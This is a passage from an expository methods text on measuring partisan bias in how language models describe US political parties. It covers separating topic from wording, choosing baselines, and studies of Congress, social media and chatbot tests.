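Xu and colleagues then applied both methods to real speeches by Republicans and Democrats. Two computational social scientists familiar with US politics rated the proposals that only one of the methods had produced. Those from the topic-adjusted method averaged 3.25 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.75 for those from the unadjusted method. Only two of the rated proposals came from the topic-adjusted method, one about economic performance and one about border security. Neither concerned moral or agency vocabulary, so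 a researcher interested in those would still have to define them in advance and count them separately.

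## Separating the party label from the topic

A gap in agency words that is too large to be chance may still come from a difference in topics. Texts about elections often use words like "win", "fight" and "attack", whichever party they describe. A model that brings up elections more often for one party will therefore give that party more agency words, even if it treats both parties the same on every topic.

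### How topics alone can create a gap

Suppose a researcher has a set of texts about each party, and every text is about either elections or health care. Agency words appear in 40% of the election texts and 20% of the health texts, and these rates are the same for both parties. But 80% of the Republican texts are about elections, compared with 30% of the Democratic ones. The overall rates are:

Republicans: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

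Democrats: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%

Republicans get agency words in 10 points more of their texts, yet the within-topic gap is zero. The whole difference is a topic effect.

Suppose the model also uses agency words slightly more often for Republicans, so that both Republican rates rise by 5 points, to 45% and 25%. The Republican total becomes 41% and the gap grows to 15 points. Wording accounts for 5 of those points, because the gap on each subject is 5 points. The other 10 come from the topic mix, because the share of election texts is 50 points higher for Republicans and election texts are 20 points more likely to contain an agency word (0.5 × 20 = 10).

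With any number of topics, the two parts are:

wording part = sum over topics of (average share of texts on the topic) × (Republican rate − Democratic rate)

topic part = sum over topics of (average rate on the topic) × (Republican share − Democratic share)

Each average is the midpoint between the two parties' figures. Economists use a version of this arithmetic, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps.

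The split is less clear when the wording gap varies by topic. Suppose the Republican rate is 50% in election texts but matches the Democratic rate of 20% in health texts. The total gap is now 18 points, and the size of the wording part depends on which party's mix of topics the researcher uses to average the gaps.

| Topic mix used for the wording part | Wording | Topic mix |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 8 points | 10 points |
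| Average of the two | 5.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Democratic | 3 points | 15 points |

All three versions are correct. A researcher should choose one before looking at the results and also report the gap for each topic separately.

The topic mix can even reverse a result. If the Republican rates were 35% and 15%, each 5 points below the Democratic rate, the Republican total would be 31%. That is still above the Democratic total of 26%, although Democrats would get more agency words on both subjects.

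### When to adjust for the topic

Whether to remove the topic part depends on who chose the topics.

If the analyst chose the topics, the topic mix is a confounder: it affects the wording and differs between the parties for reasons unrelated to how the model responds to the label. For example, if the analyst asked mostly about Republicans' campaigns and Democrats' health plans, the 10 points would reflect the analyst's prompts, and only the 5-point wording gap would be evidence about the model.

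If the prompt gave the party label but left the topic open, the topic mix is a mediator, a step through which the label affects the wording. When a model is asked "What are Republicans in Congress like?" and writes mostly about elections, that focus is part of how it portrays Republicans. Adjusting for topic would remove 10 points of the 15-point difference that readers encounter, so the researcher should report both figures, 15 points overall and 5 points on the same subject.

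When two prompts ask the same open question and differ only in the party label, any systematic difference in the topics of the responses comes from the label, so topic can only be a mediator. Topic becomes a confounder when the prompts differ in something besides the label, as in BOLD, where the openings about left-wing and right-wing ideologies came from different sentences.

*Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019), a study of speeches in Congress, adjusts for characteristics that are related to party and affect speech, but whose effect people wouldn't normally consider a party difference. The main example is region. Southern and northern politicians tend to belong to different parties and use different phrases, but a regional expression isn't partisan just because one party has more members from that region.

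### Fixing the topic in the prompt

The most reliable way to measure the within-topic gap is to name the topic in the prompt, as in "Describe how Republicans in Congress approach health care", and then swap the party label. Sorting open answers by topic afterward is less reliable because answers sorted under the same topic can be about different things. For example, a model might mention health care for Republicans only when it describes attempts to repeal a law, and for Democrats whenever it lists their goals.

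Fixed topics reduce this problem without removing it, because a model can still write about different aspects of health care for each party. The choice of topics also affects the result. In the example with uneven gaps, a study of health care alone would find no difference, while a study of elections alone would find a 10-point difference. A topic's name can also favour one party's vocabulary, since "gun violence" and "gun rights" tend to get different answers. Because the researcher chooses the topics, fixed-topic prompts can't show which ones the model would have written about otherwise, so a full study also needs open questions.

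### Adjusting for topic afterward

Researchers who already have the texts can use matching, regression or a topic model.

Matching means pairing each Republican text with a Democratic text on the same subject and discarding any text left without a partner. In the invented example, each party has 100 texts. The 80 Republican and 30 Democratic texts about elections make 30 pairs, and the 20 Republican and 70 Democratic texts about health make 20. The comparison is easy to understand, but it discards half the data, and 60% of the remaining texts are about elections, which was not true of either party's original texts.

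Regression keeps all the texts. It estimates the effects of party and topic together:

agency rate = a + b × Republican + c × election + d × Republican × election

"Republican" is 1 for texts about Republicans and 0 for texts about Democrats, and "election" is 1 for election texts and 0 for health texts. The last term, called an interaction, lets the party gap differ by topic. In the example with a 5-point gap on both topics, b is 5 and d is 0. In the uneven example, b is 0 and d is 10, so the gap appears only in election texts.

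Without the interaction, the regression estimates a single gap for all topics. It gives more weight to topics on which both parties have plenty of texts, so in the uneven example the estimate would be about 5.8 points, which doesn't describe either topic. Regression also can't measure a gap on a topic that comes up for only one party. This is easy to miss in a model without the interaction, because the model applies the gap from the other topics to that one.

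*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examines reward models, programs that score possible answers while a chatbot is being trained. The researchers predicted each political statement's score from the reward model, the topic, the statement's political lean and the interaction of topic and lean. Including the interaction let them see which issues showed the most bias.

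Topic models are useful when nobody has labelled the texts. They find groups of words that tend to occur together and treat each group as a topic. Ordinary topic models ignore the fact that people can discuss one topic in different words, but some versions allow for it. Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, used one that predicts how often a phrase occurs in a speech by adding up the following product over all topics:

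(amount of the topic in the speech) × (usual frequency of the phrase in the topic) × exp(speaker's position × phrase's lean in the topic)

A speaker at position 0 is neutral and uses the usual wording. A speaker at position 1 uses a phrase with a lean of 0.4 about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as often as a neutral speaker would on the same topic.

Hofmarcher and colleagues applied this model to 614,613 speeches from 1981 to 2017, using 25 topics. They didn't give the model the senators' party labels. The two parties' estimated positions largely overlapped for roughly the first decade. The typical Republican and the typical Democrat then moved apart, and from 1997 the middle halves of the two parties no longer overlapped. A study of chatbot answers could replace the speaker's position with the party label, so that the phrase's lean would measure the wording difference within each topic.

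A topic model may treat a difference in wording as a difference in subject. If "block", "obstruct" and "filibuster" often occur together, the model may put them in a topic of their own. An analyst who adjusts for that topic will remove the difference the study was meant to find. Hiding the moral and agency words before assigning topics prevents this, although it leaves less text to work with.

With any method, the split between topic and wording depends on the number of topics. The whole gap counts as wording if a single topic covers everything, and as topic if every phrase has its own. No number in between is correct, so it helps to repeat the analysis with broader and narrower topics to see how much the split changes.

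### Topic and wording in Congress

Gentzkow and colleagues made the best-known attempt to separate topic from wording in political speech. They counted 287 million uses of 508,352 two-word phrases in the record of Congress from 1873 to 2016.

They measured how easily an observer could guess a speaker's party. The observer starts out thinking that either party is equally likely, hears one phrase, and updates. If Republicans use a phrase with probability q_R and Democrats with probability q_D, then:

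probability that the speaker is Republican = q_R ÷ (q_R + q_D)

Partisanship is the probability that the observer gives to the speaker's true party, averaged over both parties and all phrases. It is 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they share no phrases. For example, suppose Republicans say "death tax" 80% of the time and "estate tax" 20% of the time, and Democrats do the reverse. Partisanship is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

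For partisanship between topics, the observer learns only the topic, not the phrase. In the invented example about elections and health care, the topic alone would give a partisanship of 0.63. For partisanship within a topic, the observer hears a phrase from that topic's vocabulary. Gentzkow and colleagues averaged the within-topic figures over 22 hand-defined topics, weighting common topics more heavily.

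They found that wording revealed much more about a speaker's party than the choice of topic did, and that it accounted for most of the recent increase in partisanship. An observer who heard a one-minute speech in 1989–90 would have guessed the party correctly 57% of the time, only slightly more than the 54% for 1873–75. By 2007–09 the figure was 73%. The gap in wording grew most on immigration, crime and religion.

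This is strong evidence that parties can differ sharply in wording on the same subject, but it is less informative about agency vocabulary. A phrase belonged to a topic only if it contained one of the topic's keywords, such as a word about taxes. "Fight back" would probably not have belonged to any topic, so the within-topic figures mostly reflect the names politicians use for policies and groups rather than the verbs they use.

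Chance differences in rare phrases can also look like partisanship. When Gentzkow and colleagues used a standard method that ignored these chance differences, partisanship seemed to be no higher today than in the past. One of their solutions was to judge how partisan each speaker's phrases were using only what other people had said. Dividing texts by topic makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer uses of each phrase. Subtracting one party's rate of agency words from the other's is safer, since chance is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. Measures that add up differences in either direction tend to come out too high in small samples.

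### Topic and wording after mass shootings

In *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media*, Demszky, Garg and colleagues (2019) applied the same measure to 4.4 million tweets about 21 mass shootings. They classed users as Democrats or Republicans by which party's politicians the users followed. To find topics, they embedded the tweets and used k-means to group them into eight clusters, including news, the investigation, solidarity, and laws and policy.

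For most of the shootings, partisanship was higher within topics than between them. It also rose within topics from 2015 to 2018 but stayed about the same between them. People differed most in how they wrote about the shooter's identity and ideology (0.55) and about laws and policy (0.54), and least in how they wrote about the news (0.51). These numbers look small because each one reflects a single word or two-word phrase, and they are comparable to the figure of about 0.53 for Congress in recent years.

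Demszky and colleagues dropped the most ambiguous tweets, those that seemed to fit two topics almost equally well. They removed between 11% and 26% of the tweets for each event this way, so their findings apply to tweets with a fairly clear subject. Many descriptions of a political party cover several subjects in one paragraph, and dropping those could remove much of the data. Splitting each answer into sentences would help keep more of it.

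The study also found that Democrats were more likely to use "should", "must", "have to" and "need to", mostly to call for change. Topic may explain part of this difference, because these words were especially common in tweets about laws and policy, which Democrats discussed more. The researchers compared the parties shooting by shooting, which held the event fixed but not the topic. The difference could shrink if they compared only tweets about laws and policy.

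In both studies, wording mattered more than topic, but this may not hold for chatbots. Members of Congress debate the same bills, and everyone in the Twitter study was reacting to the same shootings. A chatbot answering an open question about a party can choose almost any subject, so topic could matter more.

### Comparing chatbots with Congress

David Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) is probably the clearest example of a method that mixes topic and wording. It compares text from language models with each party's favourite phrases in Congress, many of which name policies or problems. A model can therefore score as closer to Democrats just by discussing the subjects that Democrats discuss.

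Rozado scored each two-word phrase in congressional remarks from 2010 to 2022 with a chi-squared statistic, which is high when one party uses the phrase much more than that party's share of all speech would predict. He removed jargon by keeping only phrases that were also reasonably common in the *New York Times*, then selected the most partisan ones.

He then gave each model 30 prompts on each of 27 policy topics, such as "Discuss ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies concerning" immigration. Each model also wrote 15 comments on each of 290 public figures. The score was:

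score = (distance from Democratic usage) − (distance from Republican usage)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sources use the phrases in the same proportions and grows as the proportions move further apart. A negative score means the model's phrases are closer to the Democrats'. All 20 chat models had negative scores, and base models leaned the same way but much less.

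Every model received prompts on the same topics, so the comparison between models is reasonably fair, but a score of zero may not indicate neutrality. "Voting rights" is both a prompt topic and one of the Democratic phrases, so a model may add to its Democratic score just by naming the subject it was asked about. A different list of topics could have shifted every model's score in one direction. Rozado points out that the Democratic phrases may also be more common in everyday English. That would help explain why RightwingGPT, a model trained to be conservative, scored only slightly on the Republican side.

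Rozado checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated strongly (r = 0.80) with the company AllSides' ratings of the outlets' political bias. This shows that the method can rank outlets from left to right. But the outlets chose their own stories, so a left-leaning outlet could get a Democratic score by covering gun violence more often, without describing it differently. A high correlation also doesn't show whether a score of zero is neutral.

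A better test of wording would compare each model's answers on a topic, such as immigration, only with congressional remarks on that topic. It could also use only competing names for the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax".

The study's three other methods have different weaknesses:

- GPT-4o mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. All the chat models mostly produced left-leaning ones. The subject is fixed here, but the measure concerns positions, not vocabulary.
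- GPT-4o mini also rated the comments on public figures as negative, neutral or positive. Chat models were more positive about figures on the left. But the figures differed in much more than party, including what they had done in office, so this was not a label swap.
- Each model took three political orientation tests ten times. On average, chat models scored left of centre and base models near the centre.

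Rozado ranked the models by putting their scores from the four methods on a common scale and averaging them. Among the chat models, a small version of Google's Gemma ranked as the least biased and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most. The four results aren't independent, because the phrase scores come from the same texts as the policy labels and the sentiment ratings. Still, all four methods put the chat models on the left. This is good evidence that models of that generation leaned left in some respects, but much weaker evidence that they used different words from Republicans when discussing the same topic.

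### The Washington Post test

The choice of questions can have a similar effect to the choice of topics, and so can the format of the answers. In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots about political issues and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

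| Model | Left-only answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The Post had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and to write at a ninth-grade level. Presenting two sides of an argument in 30 words is difficult. Some of the questions also had a "right-wing" answer that few Republicans would give. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and according to The Decoder, only Gemini offered an argument in favour.

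A critic of the test reran it on two of the models, removing these features one at a time. In the last step, the critic kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
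| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, removing the instructions lowered the figure by about 46 points, and removing the fringe questions lowered it by another 18. The format seems to matter more in absolute terms, but the relative effects are similar, since each step cut the remaining share by more than half. The result also depends on the order of the steps. The critic removed the questions after lifting the instructions, and removing them with the 30-word limit still in place might have made a larger or smaller difference.

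Splitting the answers by question group makes the effect of question choice easier to see. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers from GPT-5.5 without special instructions, 95 to the questions the critic kept and 55 to the fringe questions. Left-only answers made up 15 of the 95 (about 16%) and 36 of the 55 (about 65%). An average over both groups therefore depends as much on the Post's mix of questions as on GPT-5.5. The critic chose the 30% cutoff, and a different cutoff would have given a different final figure.

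Length explained only part of the format effect. The Post's instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to matter more than the ninth-grade reading level, although the difference was within the margin of error. The critic suspects that the word "essay" prompted the models to argue for one side. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found that prompt wording, answer format and the language of the test can change a model's measured political position.

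An answer can present both sides and still favour one, so the drop to 15.8% doesn't mean that the lean had almost disappeared. When the critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers to the remaining questions more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, and 21.1% gave right-leaning arguments no serious consideration. Judged as a whole, 67.4% were at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. Claude Opus 4.8 was more balanced: 29.5% of its answers showed some preference for the left, and 81.1% were even-handed overall.

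The two judges may share some of these leanings, but they agreed on most answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's labels in 178 of 180 cases. GPT-5.5 probably did lean left on these questions, but it was much less one-sided than one would conclude from the 80% figure.

The Post asked about policies, so its results don't show how the models describe the parties. But a strict word limit could affect a label swap in much the same way. If a model can make only one point about each party, it will probably give the most typical one, perhaps a value for one party and a tactic for the other. In a longer answer, it might mention both a value and a tactic for each party. Running the same label swap with short and long answers would show how much of the gap depends on the limit.

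### Which party holds power

Even when the topic and format are the same, politicians talk differently depending on whether their party is in government or in opposition. Wang and Inbar (2020), in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, studied 687,360 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to early 2018 and about 2.6 million speeches from 1981 to 2017.

They measured moral language with embeddings instead of word counts. For each of the five moral foundations, they chose four words for the virtue and four for the vice. The words for the virtue of fairness, for example, were "fairness", "equality", "justice" and "rights". They averaged the embeddings of each group of four and calculated how similar each tweet or speech was to that average. A text can therefore score high on fairness without containing any of the four words, but a text about voting rights may score high because of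 its subject.

In the tweets, Democrats used more moral language than Republicans in all ten categories, by 0.19 to 0.39 standard deviations. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress for that whole period, so this gap could reflect Democrats being in the minority rather than a stable difference between the parties. After Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2016, moral language increased among members of both parties, and in nine of the ten categories it increased more among Democrats.

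The speeches cover 36 years, during which control of both chambers changed several times. Over that longer period, Democrats used more moral language than Republicans in only two of the ten categories, the virtues of care and fairness. The parties did not differ significantly in the other eight. Whether a party held the majority mattered more. In each chamber, the minority party used more moral language in seven categories, and this was equally true of Democrats and Republicans. The clearest exception was positive language about authority, such as "respect" and "tradition", which the majority party used more.

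Wang and Inbar started their analysis with speeches from 1981 because Democrats had controlled both chambers almost without a break for the previous fifty years. In speeches from those fifty years, the effects of being a Democrat and being in the majority would have been nearly impossible to separate. Statistical adjustment can't fix this, because there are hardly any speeches by Democrats in the minority or Republicans in the majority to compare. Gentzkow and colleagues also treated majority status as a confounder and adjusted for it.

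A language model could pick up the same pattern from its training text. If much of that text comes from years when one party was out of power, the model may associate that party's name with the moral language of opposition. Being in or out of power could also affect agency words, since a majority can pass bills and a minority is more likely to try to block them. Wang and Inbar's results don't directly show either effect, because they studied what politicians say, not how other people or language models describe them.

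A researcher can test for this by stating in the prompt which party holds power. The prompts would ask about each party in Congress, once as the majority and once as the minority. Suppose moral words appear in 10% of sentences about a majority and 14% of sentences about a minority, regardless of party. If the model writes about Democrats as the minority and Republicans as the majority by default, prompts that don't mention power will produce a 4-point gap between the parties. The gap will disappear when the prompts give both parties the same status.

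## Choosing a baseline: equal treatment, human language or the facts

Suppose a gap survives all of these checks. When the subject is health care, a model uses agency words in 30% of its sentences about Republicans and 24% of its sentences about Democrats, and the 6-point gap is consistent across prompts. To call that gap too large, a researcher needs a baseline, which is the gap there ought to be:

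excess gap = model's gap − baseline gap

Under equal treatment, the baseline gap is zero. A human baseline is the gap in what people write about the two parties on the same subject. A factual baseline is the gap that an accurate account of the parties' actions would contain. With invented figures for the last two, the same model gets three different verdicts:

| Baseline | Baseline gap | Excess gap | Verdict on the model |
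|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 0 points | +6 | Gives Republicans too many agency words |
| Human language | 9 points | −3 | Differs less between the parties than people do |
| The facts | 4 points | +2 | Exaggerates a real difference |

A baseline taken from data also has a margin of error. If the margin is 2 points for the model's gap and 4 for the human gap, the margin for the difference is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. The −3 in the table could then be due to chance.

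### The case for each baseline

Equal treatment requires no data except the model's own answers, so nobody can skew the result by picking a convenient comparison. It also suits a product that people of both parties use. But it leaves no room for real differences between the parties, as the earlier example of the blocked bills showed.

Comparing a model's language with people's shows whether the model adds to a difference that readers would encounter anyway. Wan and Chang needed human-written biographies to show that models exaggerate gender differences, and Argyle and colleagues judged GPT-3's word lists against lists that people had written. The drawback is that people insult their opponents, so a chatbot can match the human baseline and still call one party corrupt as often as the public does.

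The case for a factual baseline is that someone who asks what Republicans did about health care wants to know what happened. This baseline works better for some kinds of words than others. Congressional records show how many bills a party blocked, and surveys show how much its voters care about fairness. But records can't settle whether a party is "honest" or "cruel", so researchers usually have to use one of the other two baselines for moral judgements.

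### Who gets called lazy

The baselines can differ widely, as they do for the word "lazy". In Pew Research Center's *As Partisan Hostility Grows, Signs of Frustration With the Two-Party System* (2022), 6,174 US adults compared members of each party with other Americans. The table shows the answers of those who identified with a party.

| Opinion | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the other party are more immoral | 72% | 63% |
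| Members of my own party are more moral | 63% | 51% |
| Members of the other party are lazier | 62% | 26% |
| Members of my own party are more hard-working | 67% | 34% |

Suppose a model calls Democrats lazy twice as often as it calls Republicans lazy. That is clearly unfair by the standard of equal treatment but unremarkable by a human standard, because Republicans are more than twice as likely to call Democrats lazy as Democrats are to call Republicans lazy. A factual baseline would require evidence of how hard each party's supporters work, such as their working hours at the same age, but the survey contains only opinions.

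The two sides accuse each other of immorality at much more similar rates. Someone using this survey as a baseline would therefore expect a small gap in moral blame and a large one in words about effort. Effort is the survey's closest measure of agency, but it is an imperfect one because a hard-working group may have no power.

Other results from the same survey would give a different baseline. When all adults judged the parties instead of their members, 43% said that "governs in an honest and ethical way" describes the Democratic Party at least somewhat well, and 37% said so of the Republican Party. The Democrats' lead was larger on being respectful and tolerant of different types of people, at 57% to 38%. A researcher could thus use answers from the same 6,174 people to set a baseline in which Democrats receive more moral blame or one in which they receive more moral praise.

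A survey baseline also depends on the year. In 2016, only 47% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats called the other party's members more immoral. A model learns from text written over many years, so a survey from a single year may be a poor match for it.

### Simulated partisans

Surveys are expensive, so a researcher might have a language model play the respondents. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* tested this with the questions from Pew's survey. Base models wrote about 40,000 backstories for invented people by answering up to ten interview questions for each, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. The researchers matched the backstories to Pew's respondents by demographics and party, then had the models answer the survey questions using the matched backstories.

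The questions covered five traits: moral, hard-working, open-minded, intelligent and honest. For each party, the researchers measured how much better its own members rated it than its opponents did, on a five-point scale. Among real people, the difference was 1.63 points for Democrats and 1.61 for Republicans. Five base models produced differences of only 0.70 to 1.32 with the long backstories, and 0.05 to 0.69 when the prompt contained just a list of demographic questions and answers.

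A different method, using GPT-4o, came closer for Republicans, at 1.49. But its simulated people agreed with each other too much. Measured in standard deviations, their hostility was over 50% greater than real partisans' hostility.

These figures average all five traits, so they don't show how well the models reproduced opinions about morality or hard work alone. They are still a good reason to use the real survey as the baseline. Most of the simulated partisans were milder than real ones, so comparing a chatbot's descriptions of the parties with theirs would make the chatbot look harsher than it is.

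### Comparing word associations

Survey ratings and a chatbot's sentences are hard to compare because they are different kinds of data. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* avoids this problem by comparing people's and models' responses to the same task. In an existing dataset, people saw about 12,000 cue words and wrote the first three words that came to mind, with 100 repetitions for each cue. Another dataset contains responses to the same cues from Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku, which are all old models now.

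The researchers turned each set of answers into a network. Every word is a point, and a link joins each cue to each of its responses. A link's strength is the number of times people or models gave that response, so if "vote" was the response to "democrat" 30 times, the link has a strength of 30. The researchers dropped links with a strength of 1 and words missing from a standard English database.

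They then used a process called spreading activation to measure how closely each party's name was connected to every other word. A program places some activation on "democrat". At each step, every word keeps half of its activation and passes the other half to its neighbours, in proportion to the strength of the links. Suppose "democrat" starts with 100 units and has two links, to "vote" with strength 30 and to "fair" with strength 10. After one step, "democrat" has 50 units, "vote" has 37.5 and "fair" has 12.5. In the next step, "fair" keeps 6.25 and passes on the rest, some of it back to "democrat".

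After a fixed number of steps, the activation on a word shows how strongly the network connects it to the starting word. The researchers repeated the process from "republican". For each of eight emotions, they took nearly 1,000 words that people associate with that emotion and calculated:

difference for a word = activation from "democrat" − activation from "republican"

A statistical test on these differences showed which party's name was closer to each emotion overall.

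| Network | Anger, disgust, fear and sadness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| People | Closer to "republican" | Closer to "democrat" |
| Mistral | Closer to "republican" | Closer to "republican" |
| Llama 3 | Closer to "democrat" | Closer to "republican" |
| Haiku | Little difference, except fear (closer to "republican") | Closer to "republican" |

Llama 3 differed from people in direction on all eight emotions. Mistral matched people on the negative emotions, but it placed all eight closer to "republican", though not always significantly. All three models went in the opposite direction from people on trust.

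That result depends on how the researchers rescaled the activation from each starting word before comparing the two parties. They tried two common methods. One divides each value by the sum of all the values (the L1 norm), and the other divides it by the square root of the sum of the squared values (the L2 norm). With the L2 norm, people's associations were stronger for "republican" on every emotion, including trust.

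An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose activation from "democrat" ends up on three words as 60, 30 and 10, and activation from "republican" as 40, 28 and 32. Dividing by the sum gives the second word 0.30 for "democrat" and 0.28 for "republican". Dividing by the square root of the sum of squares gives it 0.44 and 0.48, which reverses the order. If one party's activation is concentrated on a few words, the second method lowers most of that party's values relative to the other's. That could explain why it pushed all eight emotions in the same direction.

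The researchers chose the first method because its results for people fitted a theory of emotion, in which opposites such as joy and sadness should attach to different parties. This is a weak reason because it selects a method by its results, and Mistral's results break the expected pattern even under that method. A better reason is that both starting words receive the same total activation, which the program only moves around, so dividing by the sum gives the share of activation that reached each word. Even so, the finding on trust reverses under another standard method, so it is not firm evidence that models and people differ.

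The party comparison also used only one pair of starting words, "democrat" and "republican", while the study's gender comparison used five pairs. The party words were in lower case, so some of their associations may be with forms of government instead of parties.

Nobody scored the party associations for morality or agency. The gender comparison came closer, because one list of its target words included "assertive", "dominant" and "forceful", and the other included "honest", "loyal" and "supportive". The models' answers are public, so a researcher could run the same calculation from the party names, using proper lists of moral and agency words.

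### Whose language counts as human

People who write about the parties mostly belong to a side, and the two sides moralise in different places. *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company* (Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel, 2025) studied Reddit comments from 2006 to 2022 by about 672,000 left-wing and 430,000 right-wing users. It counted users as left-wing if they had written at least ten comments in left-leaning forums and none in right-leaning ones, and applied the reverse rule to right-wing users. Everyone in the study had also commented in non-political forums with a mixed audience, such as r/Music and r/Parenting.

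The researchers trained separate word embeddings on each side's comments in each setting. They scored every word on whether it was closer to terms for the right or the left, and on whether it was closer to "moral" or "immoral". The correlation between the two scores measures how strongly a group's language links the other side with immorality. In this table, a higher number always means a stronger link.

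| Users | Among their own side | In mixed company |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Right-wing | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Left-wing users moralised about equally in both settings. Right-wing users moralised much more among themselves. The difference came from openly political forums such as r/Conservative, where the correlation was 0.43. In forums that lean right but aren't about politics, such as r/Hunting, the correlation was 0.23, about the same as for left-wing users.

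Whether a human baseline aims stronger moral language at the left or the right could therefore depend on which forums it comes from. The stronger language would be aimed at the left in a collection with equal amounts of text from each side's own forums, but at the right in a collection from music and parenting forums. Both are samples of how Americans write, and a model trained mostly on one could look biased compared with the other.

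The mixed-company result for right-wing users is the least certain of the four. Mamakos and colleagues listed the ten words that each side most associated with the other in those forums. The left's list for the right included "fundamentalist", "homophobic" and "abusive". The right's list for the left included "arts", "zoo", "paradise" and "hostel", which have little to do with politics. Their 2024 working paper on the same data lists the six word pairs that defined left and right. Only two name the parties, and three are forms of "conservative" and "liberal". "Arts" probably ranked first because people write "liberal arts". The low correlation of 0.12 may partly reflect such noise, along with one explanation the researchers suggest, that right-wing users hold back in mixed company.

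Politicians are another possible source of human language. *Mapping moral language on US presidential primary campaigns reveals rhetorical networks* compared the tweets of 17 candidates from 2016 by their use of 574 moral terms. A program that grouped candidates by shared vocabulary found two groups, which reflected the two parties. Only three of the 17 were Democrats, and the grouping was weaker when the researchers added candidates from 2020. Like the phrases from Congress, these words show how a party talks rather than how others describe it.

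A single human average hides all of this. A more informative method is to collect descriptions of each party from its members, its opponents and writers with no declared side, and compare the model with each group separately. A model might describe one party as its opponents do and the other as its members do, and could still look typical when compared with an average of all three groups.

### When models exaggerate a real difference

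People's beliefs about the parties often have some basis in fact. In *Seeing beyond political affiliations* (Bruchmann, Koopmann-Holm and Scherer, 2018), 314 Americans looked at a Facebook profile whose supposed owner had shared a political article, then answered a moral questionnaire as they thought that person would. They relied on the stereotype that Democrats value fairness and Republicans value obedience to authority. The parties' supporters do differ somewhat in this way, so checking a description against the facts means checking whether it gets the size of the difference right.

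Jeoung and colleagues explain exaggeration with an idea from psychology called the representativeness heuristic. People tend to judge a group by what sets it apart, even if most of its members don't fit. Red hair is a standard example. About 10% of people of Irish descent have it, but because fewer than 2% of people worldwide do, many people overestimate how common it is among the Irish. For two parties, the formula is:

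representativeness of an answer for Republicans = share of Republicans who give it ÷ share of Democrats who give it

A keyword list shows what is distinctive in a model's descriptions, but it can leave out most of what the model usually writes. If "obstruct" appears in 3% of answers about one party and 1% of answers about the other, it is three times as common in answers about the first party, yet 97% of those answers don't contain it.

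To measure exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. In most of them, people placed themselves and then each party on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 was the more conservative end. The researchers asked six models to place the parties, generally 20 times per question.

On health insurance, 1 meant a government plan and 7 meant private insurance:

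| Source | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What supporters said about themselves | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Where people placed the parties | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Where GPT-3.5 placed the parties | 6.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

People slightly overstated the real gap, and the estimate from GPT-3.5, an old model, was more than twice the real gap. Across the ten questions, the average exaggeration of Republicans' position (γ in the earlier discussion of moral ratings) was 0.44 for people and ranged from 0.59 to 1.66 across the models.

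One question, on women's rights, raises the human average a lot. The parties' supporters differed by less than 0.3 points on it, and γ divides the error by that gap, so a modest error gave people a score of 3.26. Without that question, the human average falls to about 0.13 and GPT-3.5's only to about 1.5, so the models' greater exaggeration doesn't depend on this outlier.

Defence spending illustrates the heuristic. The most common Republican answer was 4, the middle of the scale. The most representative answer was 6, which Republicans gave 2.4 times as often as Democrats did. GPT-4 placed Republicans 1.4 points too high, and GPT-3.5 placed them 2 points too high. On the general scale from liberal to conservative, the most common and most representative answers were the same, and the largest error among the four models compared was 0.9 points. The heuristic predicts this difference, but the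 comparison covers only two questions.

The small version of Llama 3 was the exception on the moral questions, where it understated Republicans' concern for authority, loyalty and purity in particular. On the policy questions, it exaggerated like the other models. The moral questionnaire had no human predictions to compare with, so models have been shown to exaggerate more than people only on policy positions.

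Some of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate. The survey file runs from 1948 to 2020, and the averages appear to pool answers from several decades. A model that correctly placed today's parties further apart would therefore be scored as exaggerating, whereas the people in the survey were placing the parties of their own time. People also placed "the Democratic Party", while the models placed "Democrats", and the researchers compared both with ordinary supporters' views of themselves. A party's leaders can hold more extreme positions than its voters, so a correct answer about the leaders could count as an error.

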